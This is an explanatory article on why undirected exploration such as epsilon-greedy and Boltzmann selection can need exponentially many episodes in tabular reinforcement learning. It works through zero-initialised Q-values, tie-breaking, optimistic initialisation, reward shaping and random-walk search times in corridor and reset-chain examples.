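# Why undirected exploration can take exponentially many episodes in reinforcement learning

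## What is undirected exploration, and how is its cost counted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions without being shown the right ones. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Since it learns only about what it has tried, it sometimes has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. The simplest way to do this is undirected exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally picks one at random. This takes a line or two of code and often works well, but on some problems the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the distance to the first reward.

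Suppose an agent must make 20 correct choices in a row to reach a reward. Each choice is between two actions, and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. Nothing along the way indicates that a choice was right. An agent that guesses gets all 20 right with probability (1/2)^20, about one in a million, so it needs about a million attempts to see the reward once. With 30 choices, it needs about a billion. Langford's encyclopedia entry, *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compares such a problem to a key lock. An agent that recorded which actions it had tried at each point would reach the reward behind 20 choices in at most 21 attempts, because each failure would rule out one wrong action.

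### States, episodes and Q-values

The **state** is the agent's situation, here its position in the row. In each state the agent picks an **action** using its **policy**, a rule that may involve chance. An **episode** is one run from the start state to termination, and the **horizon**, H, is the number of actions in it.

The usual mathematical model is the **Markov decision process**. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the expected reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know p or R when it starts.

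The agent tries to maximise the **return**, the sum of the rewards from now until the end. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). When the horizon is fixed and known, γ can be 1.

The **Q-value** of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent has only estimates of these numbers. Q-learning, the standard method for improving them, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, and after every step from s to s′ with reward r it changes one entry:

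$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the best value available in the next state) and the old table entry, which estimates the same quantity. The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

Murphy gives an example with three states in a row and a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, with γ = 0.9, η = 1 and every entry initially zero. The first episode happens to end at the reward, and it changes only the entry for stepping forward from the last state, which becomes 1. In the second episode, the entry for stepping forward from the middle state becomes 0.9, and in the third, the entry for the first state becomes 0.81. The value spreads back one state per episode, but only after the agent has first reached the reward.

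### Two ways to add randomness

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would be greedy, and it could settle for good on a mediocre action because it had never tried a better one. **Epsilon-greedy** selection takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws an action uniformly from all |A| of them:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/|A| & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest Q-value in } s\\ \varepsilon/|A| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

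The random draw can also pick the greedy action, so with two actions and ε = 0.1 the agent takes the non-greedy action 5% of the time.

**Boltzmann** selection, also called softmax, grades the probabilities by the Q-values themselves:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}$$

Boltzmann selection is almost greedy when the temperature τ is near zero and almost uniform when τ is high. Murphy compares it with epsilon-greedy on pairs of estimates, using τ = 1 and ε = 0.1. When the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, epsilon-greedy takes the lower action 5% of the time and Boltzmann takes it 45% of the time. When they are 1 and 9, epsilon-greedy still takes the lower action 5% of the time, but Boltzmann almost never does. Boltzmann selection therefore explores mostly when the estimates are close. But its probabilities depend only on the current estimates, so an estimate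 based on a thousand trials has the same effect as an equal estimate based on none.

### Thrun's distinction

Sebastian Thrun coined the term "undirected exploration". His 1992 paper, *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, divides exploration methods into undirected and directed ones. As Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) restate the division in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, undirected methods rely on randomness in choosing actions and use no knowledge specific to exploration, while directed methods use what the agent has recorded about its own learning to steer it towards what it does not yet know. Pure random walks, epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann selection are undirected, whereas counting visits and heading for the least-visited state is directed. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, a paper from the same period, Thrun and Moller wrote,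 "Exploration happens by chance and is thus undirected." They objected that random actions keep the agent busy in regions it already knows well while other regions stay poorly explored.

Undirected exploration can still respond to reward, as Boltzmann selection does through the Q-values. This is one reason why Amin and colleagues replace Thrun's single distinction by asking separately whether reward influences the exploratory choices and whether those choices draw on a memory of the places visited. Memory matters more for the cost of exploration. Undirected exploration is also called "dithering", which fits an agent that reconsiders at every step and never carries out a plan to get somewhere new.

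An agent that is greedy at every step can still explore systematically if its Q-values start far too high, because each visit lowers an estimate and leaves the untried actions looking best. *Efficient Exploration*, a chapter of lecture notes from Technion, therefore lists optimistic initial values among the directed methods. Whether an agent's exploration is directed depends on both its selection formula and whether its Q-values reflect what it has tried.

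### How long a rare event takes

If an event has probability p in each episode, independently of the others, it takes 1/p episodes on average to happen for the first time. We use this fact to calculate the number of episodes exploration takes. To derive it, let W be the average wait. The agent always uses one episode, and with probability 1 − p the event hasn't happened and the average remaining wait is still W, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

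The number of episodes before the first success varies widely around its average of 1/p. After 1/p episodes, the chance of having had no success is still about 37%. Success can also come early, but the chance of one within the first n episodes is at most np. For the lock with 20 choices, the chance of a success within 10,000 episodes is just under 1%.

Thrun and Moller's experiment illustrates the rule. They simulated a robot in a room with one obstacle and restarted it whenever it hit the obstacle or a wall. Moving at random, the robot had a probability of 0.0007 of reaching the goal in a given run, or about one success in 1,430 runs. Their results list 9,993 crashes in 10,000 random runs.

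The rule applies only when p is the same in every episode, as it is for an agent that learns nothing from its failures. If p varies but never rises above some ceiling, the average wait is still at least one divided by that ceiling.

### Regret and sample complexity

Counting episodes until the first reward is the crudest measure of cost. The theory mostly uses two others. **Regret** is the total reward lost during learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. Over K episodes it is

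$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( V^{*} - V^{\pi_k} \big)$$

where V* is the expected return of the best policy and V^{π_k} that of the policy the agent follows in episode k.

**Sample complexity** is the number of time steps at which the agent's current policy is worth less than the optimal one by more than a fixed tolerance. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) use this definition, which Sham Kakade gave in 2003, in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. Each such step counts as one mistake, however large the shortfall and whenever it occurs. They write the tolerance as ε, as most authors do, but here it is α to avoid confusion with the unrelated ε of epsilon-greedy. In problems that restart, one can count episodes instead of steps.

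If the reward is 1, each episode an agent spends guessing at the lock adds almost exactly 1 to the regret and 1 to the count of bad episodes, so a million episodes of guessing add about a million to each. The two measures diverge once the agent has found the reward. Suppose it has perfect Q-values but keeps ε at 0.1. It makes all 20 choices correctly with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, so it loses an average of 0.64 per episode for as long as ε stays at 0.1. This loss comes from continuing to explore and is separate from the regret built up while searching for the reward.

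### Polynomial and exponential, and in what

An algorithm is efficient in this literature if its sample complexity is polynomial. Strehl and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes stays below some polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/α, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The last quantity replaces the horizon H when rewards are discounted. A quantity is exponential in the horizon if it grows like c^H for some c greater than 1, so that each further step multiplies it by roughly c.

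| Choices in a row (H) | H³ | 2^H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 10^15 |
| 100 | 1 million | about 10^30 |

The two columns are nearly equal at ten choices, so it is hard to tell from a short test problem which kind of growth an algorithm has. At 50 choices, if the number of episodes grows exponentially, an agent running a thousand episodes a second would need over 35,000 years.

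A polynomial bound can still be large. For R-max, a directed algorithm, Strehl and colleagues give a bound of S²A/(α³(1 − γ)⁶), leaving out logarithmic factors. With 20 states, two actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is about 5 × 10^13 steps, while guessing takes a million guesses. With 100 states and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2 × 10^19 steps, while guessing takes 10^30 guesses. These worst-case bounds establish the rate of growth, but Strehl and colleagues call them too conservative for problems met in practice.

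It also matters whether the exponent contains the horizon or the number of states. The two are equivalent in the lock, which has one state per choice. Suppose instead that every sequence of 20 choices leads to its own end state, and only one of the million or so end states has the reward. Guessing again takes a million episodes on average. Even an agent that remembers every end state it has tried takes half a million. No exploration method can do much about that, because the environment itself is exponentially large. The criticism of undirected exploration concerns environments with few states, where the agent could have visited everything quickly. Langford states a theorem that in some Markov decision processes with S states and A actions, epsilon-greedy exploration needs on the order of A^S exploratory actions to find a good policy, with probability at least one half. He compares this with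 a lower bound for all algorithms that is only of order SA.

### Learning in the limit

This is consistent with the best-known theorem about Q-learning, that its tabular estimates converge to the true Q-values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Undirected rules can try every action infinitely often. Szita and Lőrincz write in *The many faces of optimism* that all paths with nonzero probability will "sooner or later" have had many visits, but they warn that this may take time exponential in the number of states. Strehl and colleagues similarly point out that the early convergence results guarantee nothing after a finite amount of experience.

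Epsilon-greedy gives every action a probability of at least ε/|A|, whatever the Q-values are. If a sequence of H actions leads to the reward, the agent therefore completes it with probability at least (ε/|A|)^H in each episode. Because this probability is above zero, the agent is certain to find the reward eventually. The average wait is at most (|A|/ε)^H episodes, which is about 10^26 for 20 choices between two actions with ε = 0.1. The wait is that long only if the Q-values favour the wrong action at every step. If they favour neither action and the agent breaks ties at random, the average wait is about a million episodes, the same as for random guessing.

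## Why does an agent whose Q-values start at zero act at random?

The average wait for the first reward depends on which actions have the highest Q-values while the agent is still searching. Very often the Q-values are all equal, because a programmer who knows nothing about the task will usually start every entry of the table at zero. If the environment gives zero reward until the agent reaches the goal, every entry stays at zero however many times the agent fails.

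### Updates that change nothing

Before the first reward, r is zero and so is every entry in the table, so the Q-learning update gives

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow 0 + \eta\,[\,0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - 0\,] = 0$$

The step leaves the table unchanged, so every Q-value stays at zero until a step brings a nonzero reward, whatever the learning rate and discount factor. In the lock with 20 choices, a failed attempt lasts about two choices on average, so an agent that has failed 100,000 times has made about 200,000 updates without changing any Q-value.

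Using the same experience more thoroughly doesn't help. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, points out that storing past actions and repeating their updates leaves the Q-values unchanged until the agent has reached the goal once. Adding up the rewards of several steps before each update doesn't help either, because the rewards are all zero until then. This argument applies to a table of Q-values that start at exactly zero, but not to a randomly initialised neural network.

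With all Q-values equal, both selection rules become uniform. In Boltzmann selection each action has weight exp(0/τ) = 1, so its probability is 1/|A| at every temperature. In epsilon-greedy selection all the actions tie for the highest value. If the agent breaks the tie at random, each action has probability

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{|A|} + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|} = \frac{1}{|A|}$$

and ε drops out. An agent with ε = 0.01 and an agent with ε = 0.5 behave identically until one of them finds a reward.

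Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, defined a Q-learning system as zero-initialised "if all its action-values are initially zero". He studied tasks that give a reward of 1 for entering a goal state and 0 otherwise, and observed that until its first success such a system "performs an unbiased random walk over the state space". "Unbiased" here means that every action is equally likely. The walk can still drift away from the goal if more actions lead away from it than towards it. For a class of such environments, Whitehead proved that the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the state space.

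### Who wins a tie

The random walk depends on random tie-breaking, which a programmer has to add on purpose. Many programs take the first of the tied actions. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes choosing the action with the smallest index as typical practice. The tutorial code in Gymnasium's *Frozenlake benchmark* instead collects all the actions with the maximal value and picks one at random.

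This detail can matter enormously. Wen and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, use a corridor of N states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other moves it back. The episode lasts N steps and only the last state pays, so the agent must move forward N − 1 times without a slip. With N = 50 that makes 49 required moves. Let ε be 0.1, and let every Q-value be zero:

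| Winner of each tie | Probability of moving forward | Average number of episodes to the first reward |
|---|---|---|
| Either action, at random | 0.5 | 2^49, about 5.6 × 10^14 |
| Always the backward action | 0.05 | 20^49, about 5.6 × 10^63 |
| Always the forward action | 0.95 | (1/0.95)^49, about 12 |

The first row is Wen and Van Roy's own figure of 2^(N−1) episodes, which they give for both epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann selection. In the third row, the epsilon-greedy agent learns nothing during the 12 episodes and reaches the reward because the forward action happens to be numbered first.

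In most environments the right action varies from state to state, and breaking ties in a fixed order then tends to do worse than chance. In this corridor, if the numbering of the actions varied between states, a fixed order would do worse than random tie-breaking if it favoured the wrong action in 11 or more of the 49 states. With ε = 0 and a fixed order, an agent may never reach the goal, because, as Koenig notes, it can cycle forever. He therefore assumes that ties are broken at random, which makes a random walk the best this kind of agent can do.

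### Untried and worthless

An action's Q-value can be zero because the agent has never tried it or because the agent has tried it ten thousand times without getting a reward. The table doesn't record which, so the selection rule treats both cases the same. Without this information, the agent needs about a million attempts to open the lock instead of at most 21.

The first remedies gave the agent information from outside its Q-values. Whitehead added a critic, an outside observer who sometimes rewards the agent for a right action or penalises it for a wrong one. The agent keeps a running average of these rewards and penalties in a second table and adds it to the Q-values when it chooses an action. Search time then grows at most linearly with the number of states. Thrun used counters that record how often the agent has taken each action. Both remedies add something to Q-learning, so it was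 reasonable at that point to conclude that plain Q-learning could not search efficiently.

### Charging for every action

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can. They kept the zero initial values and the plain Q-learning update, but gave the agent a reward of r = −1 for every action instead of 1 for reaching the goal. The run ends at the goal.

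Both versions describe the same task, because the best policy in each takes the shortest path to the goal. Suppose the shortest path from some state has d steps. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1, the best action in that state has value γ^(d−1). This is positive, so an initial value of zero is too low, or pessimistic. If each action instead gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the best action has value −d, so an initial value of zero is too high, or optimistic.

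With an optimistic start, tried actions no longer share the value zero with untried ones. After the agent first takes an action, that action's Q-value becomes the reward of −1 plus the best value in the next state, which is at most zero. A tried action therefore has a value of −1 or lower, while an untried one still has zero, so a greedy agent takes an untried action whenever its current state offers one. If the agent has already tried every action in some state, the best value there is −1 or lower, and an action leading to that state falls to −2 or lower at its next update. Greedy choices therefore lead the agent away from the states it knows best, without any randomness.

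*Exploration with and without a Map*, a workshop paper by Koenig and Simmons from the same year, describes an environment that is as hard as possible for such an agent. The states are numbered in a line, and from each one the agent can move one state forward or jump back to any earlier state. The following run uses four states, with the goal at state 4, γ = 1 and η = 1. The agent is greedy and breaks every tie in the least favourable way.

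| Step | State | Q-values in that state | Agent moves to | New Q-value of that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | to 2: 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | to 1: 0, to 3: 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | to 2: −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | to 1: −2, to 3: 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | to 1: 0, to 2: 0, to 4: 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 6 | 2 | to 1: −2, to 3: −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | to 1: 0, to 2: −2, to 4: 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 8 | 1 | to 2: −1 | 2 | −2 |
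| 9 | 2 | to 1: −2, to 3: −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 | 3 | to 1: −2, to 2: −2, to 4: 0 | 4 (goal) | −1 |

At step 4 the agent does not repeat the jump it made at step 2, because that jump now has a value of −2. If the environment gave a reward only at the goal, the same agent with the same tie-breaking would move back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever.

Koenig and Simmons prove that in an environment with n states the agent reaches the goal within O(n³) steps, meaning at most a constant times n³. To see why, let U(s) be the highest Q-value in state s, and let T be the sum of all the Q-values. When the agent takes the best action in s and arrives in s′, one entry changes from U(s) to −1 + U(s′). T therefore changes by −1 + U(s′) − U(s), and T − U(current state) falls by 1. This difference starts at zero, and U is zero at the goal, so on arrival T equals minus the number of steps taken. (In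 the table above, the six final entries add up to −10.) No entry ever drops below its true value, which is at least −n, and there are at most n² entries if no two actions in a state lead to the same place. T therefore can't fall below −n³, so the agent reaches the goal in at most n³ steps.

With ten states in the awkward environment, this calculation gives at most 321 steps, however the agent breaks ties. An agent that chooses uniformly at random needs about 703,000 steps on average. A cleverer algorithm could not improve much on the cubic rate in the worst case. Koenig and Simmons show that any algorithm with no prior knowledge can need (n³ − n)/6 steps here, or 165 for ten states, if it tries the backward jumps first. They also give another environment in which an agent that maps its surroundings as it explores needs a number of steps proportional to n², while Q-learning can need a number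 proportional to n³.

The proof assumes that every action has a fixed outcome that takes the agent to a different state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The bound also counts steps in one unbroken run, whereas the corridor of Wen and Van Roy restarts after N steps. Chance outcomes are the more serious difficulty, as Koenig explains. Suppose an action leads to a state near the goal half the time and to a remote one otherwise. If the first few tries all end in the remote state, the action's estimated value falls below its true value, and a greedy agent may never take the action again and so never correct the estimate. The agent may therefore sometimes have to take actions that look inferior, whereas greedy choices alone explore enough when outcomes are fixed. Koenig left the analysis of chance outcomes to future work.

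He also proved that changing the initial values can have the same effect as changing the reward. If the reward is still 1 at the goal and all the Q-values start at 1/γ, the agent takes exactly the same actions as one that starts at zero and receives −1 for each action, provided both break ties the same way. The proof translates each value Q of the first agent into −1 − log_γ Q for the second. This preserves the order of the values and turns 1/γ into 0 and γ^(d−1) into −d. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, therefore present the two changes as alternatives. Both change where the initial values lie relative to the rewards, which determines how the agent explores.

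### Shaping rewards are initial values in disguise

Practitioners often try to help an agent by adding extra rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Careless bonuses can change what the best policy is, for instance by making it profitable to circle around a bonus forever. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s), a guess at how good the state is, and the agent receives an extra reward for each step from s to s′ of

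$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, these extras cancel around any loop, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

It would be natural to expect such rewards to cure the problem of the unchanging zeros, since the agent now gets feedback at every step. But Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proved that they do exactly what a different set of initial values would do. He compares two learners. One receives the shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but each of its initial Q-values is higher by Φ(s). Suppose both make the same step from s to s′ with an ordinary reward r. The shaped learner changes its entry by η times

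$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The unshaped learner's entries are Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Substituting them into the ordinary Q-learning rule gives the same expression, so the two tables still differ by exactly Φ(s) after each update. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action is greedy. In Boltzmann selection, it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Given the same experience, the two learners therefore choose their next action with identical probabilities.

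The penalty of 1 per action fits this scheme too. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). For c = −1 and γ = 0.9 the potential is 10, so the penalty has the same effect as raising all the agent's initial values by 10. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of shift in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, using a grid maze with a single reward in the far corner. Q-learning with a constant subtracted from every reward found the goal faster than both epsilon-greedy and exploration based on visit counts.

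The equivalence fails if the shift also applies at the end of an episode, because the potential of a final state has to be zero. Suppose a wrong choice in the lock ends the episode instead of sending the agent back to the start, and the agent receives −1 for each choice and +1 for opening the lock. Opening it then brings a total of −20 + 1 = −19, while failing at the first choice brings only −1, so the best policy is to fail at once. Koenig and Simmons avoid this problem because only the goal ends the run in their tasks. Müller and Kudenko criticise Sun and colleagues for leaving out the condition that final states have zero potential.

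Müller and Kudenko also work out how the first update changes a table whose entries all start at Q₀. The new value is r + γQ₀, where r includes any shaping reward. It is lower than Q₀ if r is less than (1 − γ)Q₀, higher if r is greater, and the same only if the two are equal, as they are when both r and Q₀ are zero. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per action, a table that starts at −10 never changes either, because −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10. If the initial values are below −10 with these numbers, the first action the agent tries looks better than the untried ones, so a greedy agent repeats it, which can be worse than acting at random.

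They tested how much the initial Q-values matter by shaping rewards with the best potential available, the true value of each state under the optimal policy. Every optimal action then has a shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one, so in principle the agent can recognise a good action as soon as it takes it. On a grid of 25 by 25 cells, Q-learning that started from zero soon found short routes, although its performance took a while to settle. When it started from 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. An agent that starts from 1 has to try every action in a state, perhaps several times, before it can tell which one is good, while one that starts from −1 can settle on an inferior action it tried early.

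Potential-based shaping leaves the return of every policy unchanged. In the tabular case, it also doesn't change the measure that Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) use in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* for how easily epsilon-greedy finds a better policy. They argue that when shaping speeds up learning, the cause is optimistic or pessimistic initial values, not epsilon-greedy exploration. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) adopts the same explanation.

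Their example is a binary tree with H levels, in which the agent goes left or right at each level and one leaf gives a reward of 1. The shaped version instead gives 1 for a correct first move and −1 for the first wrong move after that. In both versions, a policy that reaches the rewarded leaf gets a total of 1 and any other policy gets 0. With the original reward and zero initial values, no Q-value changes until the agent reaches the rewarded leaf by chance, which takes exponentially many episodes. With the shaped reward and the same initial values, the agent soon learns that the correct first move is worth 1. After that, each wrong move it tries gets a value of −1 while the untried correct move stays at 0, so the agent learns the whole path in a number of episodes proportional to H/ε.

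This potential gives the agent far more information than a fixed penalty per action, since the designer had to know the path to write it down. Yet the agent can use that information only if the initial values suit it. When Dann and colleagues start the shaped version at −1 instead of zero, the agent again needs exponentially many episodes. A wrong turn off the path has a value of −1 once the agent has tried it, which is also the initial value of the right turn it has never taken, so the agent chooses between them at random. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the potential of 1 along the path cancels the initial −1 there, so beyond the first move the agent is learning the original task with every Q-value on the path starting at zero.

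## How long does random action take to reach a distant reward?

An agent that starts with zero Q-values and breaks ties at random chooses every action with equal probability until its first reward, so its search is a random walk. The length of the walk depends on the distance to the reward, the number of steps allowed per episode, and how far a wrong step sets the agent back. Crossing a line of 50 states takes an average of 2,450 steps if a wrong step moves the agent back one state, but about 10^15 if it returns the agent to the start.

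### A corridor with no time to spare

Wen and Van Roy number the states of their corridor from 0 to N − 1 and start the agent in state 0. The forward action moves it to the next state and the backward action to the previous one, except that in state 0 the backward action leaves it in place. The agent cannot leave the last state, where every action gives a reward of 1. All other actions give 0. An episode consists of N actions. If the first N − 1 are all forward, the agent reaches the last state with one action left, and the return is 1. A single backward action among them makes it too late to collect the reward, and the return is 0.

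In a corridor of N states, a random walk makes N − 1 forward moves in a row with probability (1/2)^(N−1), so it takes 2^(N−1) episodes on average to reach the first reward, and each added state doubles that number.

The regret follows from the same probability. Suppose, generously, that the agent acts perfectly in every episode after its first success. Episode k then adds 1 to the regret only if the first k episodes have all failed, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. Summing over K episodes gives Wen and Van Roy's lower bound on the expected regret:

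$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-p)^k = \big(2^{N-1}-1\big)\Big(1-\big[1-2^{-(N-1)}\big]^{K}\Big)$$

As K grows, the bound approaches 2^(N−1) − 1, the average number of failures before the first success. While K is small compared with 2^(N−1), the bound is almost exactly K, so the agent misses nearly all the available reward.

| States (N) | Average number of episodes to the first reward | Probability of a reward within 1,500 episodes | Lower bound on regret over 1,500 episodes |
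|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 0.95 | 484 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 0.003 | 1,497.9 |
| 30 | 5.4 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^−6 | 1,499.998 |
| 50 | 5.63 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^−12 | 1,500 − 2 × 10^−9 |

Wen and Van Roy simulated their directed algorithm on the 50-state corridor for 1,500 episodes. They give the regret of undirected exploration over the same period as at least 1,500 − 3 × 10^−12. The 3 × 10^−12 is the expected reward of an agent that keeps acting at random even after it succeeds. Their formula allows for an agent that acts perfectly after its first success, so the corresponding figure in the table is about 750 times as large. Both figures are negligible compared with 1,500.

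These figures don't depend on storing the Q-values in a table. Wen and Van Roy derive them for least-squares value iteration, a classical method that represents Q-values as a weighted sum of numerical features and finds the weights by regression. The regression fits each Q-value to the reward just received plus the best estimated value in the next state. Before the first reward, all these targets are zero, so the estimates remain zero for any choice of features. This was true even in Wen and Van Roy's experiment, where one of the features was the true Q-function. The agent would have acted perfectly with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others, but until it received a reward, its data gave no evidence for those weights.

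### After the first success

How quickly the agent learns from its first reward depends on the learning method. Least-squares value iteration stores every transition the agent has seen and, after each episode, fits the values backward from the last action to the first. If the features can represent each value separately, one pass carries the reward back to state 0, and in the next episode the greedy action is forward in every state on the path. With ε fixed at 0.1, random actions still prevent the agent from reaching the reward in about eleven episodes out of twelve.

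One-step Q-learning is slower because, as Whitehead notes, it updates only the most recent state and action. After the first success, only the Q-value of the rewarded action is positive. The Q-value of the step into the last state is still zero, because the last state had a value of zero when the agent entered it. The agent therefore behaves as before until it reaches the last state, so its second success takes another 2^(N−1) episodes on average.

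The second success gives a positive value to the step from state N − 2 into the last state. To move the value back one state further, the agent now needs only N − 2 lucky choices, then N − 3, and so on. If the table has a separate entry for each state at each step of the episode, as in Wen and Van Roy's formulation, the average number of episodes until the value reaches the start is

$$2^{N-1} + \big(2^{N-1} + 2^{N-2} + \dots + 2\big) = 3\cdot 2^{N-1} - 2$$

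With ten states, the wait is 1,534 episodes instead of 512. One-step updating therefore roughly triples the wait but doesn't change its rate of growth. Replaying stored transitions would remove most of the extra delay, though it doesn't help before the first reward.

### Longer episodes

The corridor is hard because of its deadline. Suppose instead that the episode continues until the agent reaches the last state, and let t_x be the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from state x to state x + 1. In state 0 the agent moves forward half the time and otherwise stays put, so t₀ = 2. From any later state the agent takes one step, and half the time this step puts it back in state x − 1, from which it must first return to x and then try again:

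$$t_x = 1 + \tfrac12\,(t_{x-1} + t_x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_x = t_{x-1} + 2$$

The successive waits are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 2(N − 1), which add up to N(N − 1), or 2,450 steps for 50 states. When every episode ends after 50 steps, the same random walk needs 2.8 × 10^16 steps on average (the 5.63 × 10^14 episodes in the table times 50 steps each).

Even modestly longer episodes shorten the wait a great deal. With 50 states, the average wait falls to about 1.2 million episodes when each lasts 100 steps, and to roughly 1,200 when each lasts 200. A random walk of T steps typically ends about √T from its start. Covering 49 states in 49 moves is therefore extremely unlikely, but a walk of a few thousand moves can be expected to go that far. Once episodes last 4,900 steps, twice the average crossing time, at least half of them reach the end.

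Shortening the episodes in this corridor to save computing time would make the search far longer. Random exploration needs exponentially many episodes in Wen and Van Roy's example because of the corridor and its time limit together.

### When a wrong step costs everything

In a reset chain, the kind of environment that the lock represents, extra time is no help. One action takes the agent from each state to the next, and the other takes it back to the start. Let e_x be the average number of steps from the start to state x. To reach state x + 1, the agent first has to reach x and then take one more action, which half the time sends it back to the beginning:

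$$e_{x+1} = e_x + 1 + \tfrac12\,e_{x+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_{x+1} = 2e_x + 2$$

Since e₀ = 0, the next values are 2, 6, 14 and 30, and in general eₓ = 2^(x+1) − 2. The last of N states is number N − 1, so a random walk takes 2^N − 2 steps on average to reach it, or about 1.1 × 10^15 steps for 50 states. This assumes that the episode never ends, and a time limit can only add to the total, by cutting off runs that might have succeeded. A wrong step in the corridor sets the agent back one state, which it usually regains soon, but a wrong step here sends it back to the start, however far it has come.

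The lock with 20 choices has 21 states, counting the open lock, so the formula gives 2,097,150 steps. This agrees with the earlier figure of about a million attempts, since an attempt lasts about two choices on average. If each state offers A actions and only one advances, the average becomes (A^N − A)/(A − 1). This grows like A^(N−1), which matches the growth in Langford's theorem up to a factor of A.

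No fixed policy does better than uniform choice in every chain. Favouring certain actions may help in a particular chain, but for every fixed policy there is a reset chain in which the advancing action in each state is the one the policy takes least often. That action has probability at most 1/A, so the agent does no better than by choosing uniformly. The lecture notes RL Theory give a general lower bound for learning from episodes produced by a fixed policy. In the worst case, finding a near-optimal policy takes at least on the order of A^min(S, H) samples. The exponent is the smaller of the number of states S and the horizon H because the agent never needs to make more correct choices in a row than the chain has states or the episode has steps.

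### When most actions lead away from the goal

An environment does not need resets to defeat a random walk, even with unlimited time. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a chain from Thrun's 1992 paper in which each state offers three actions. Two of them move the agent one state to the left and one moves it to the right, towards the goal. As in the corridor, a wrong step costs only a single state. But an agent that chooses uniformly steps backward twice as often as forward, so the recursion becomes

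$$t_x = 1 + \tfrac23\,(t_{x-1} + t_x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_x = 2t_{x-1} + 3$$

Each state now takes more than twice as long to pass as the one before it. Kakade and Langford give the total for n states as 3(2^n − n − 1) steps, which is on the order of 10^15 for n = 50.

| States | Corridor without a deadline | Reset chain | Two actions back, one forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1,022 | 3,039 |
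| 20 | 380 | 1.0 million | 3.1 million |
| 30 | 870 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 3.2 × 10^9 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 3.4 × 10^15 |

The entries are average numbers of steps, and the shortest path is one step less than the number of states in every column.

Forward and backward steps are equally likely in the corridor, while backward steps are twice as likely in Thrun's chain. Whitehead's theorem gives the point between these two cases at which the growth in search time becomes exponential. It applies to environments in which every action has an inverse and no state is more than k steps from the goal. Except at the outer edge, every state has the same number of actions leading towards the goal as every other state, and likewise for actions that lead away from it or leave the distance unchanged. Only the distance to the goal then matters, so the search reduces to a random walk along a line from 0 to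 k.

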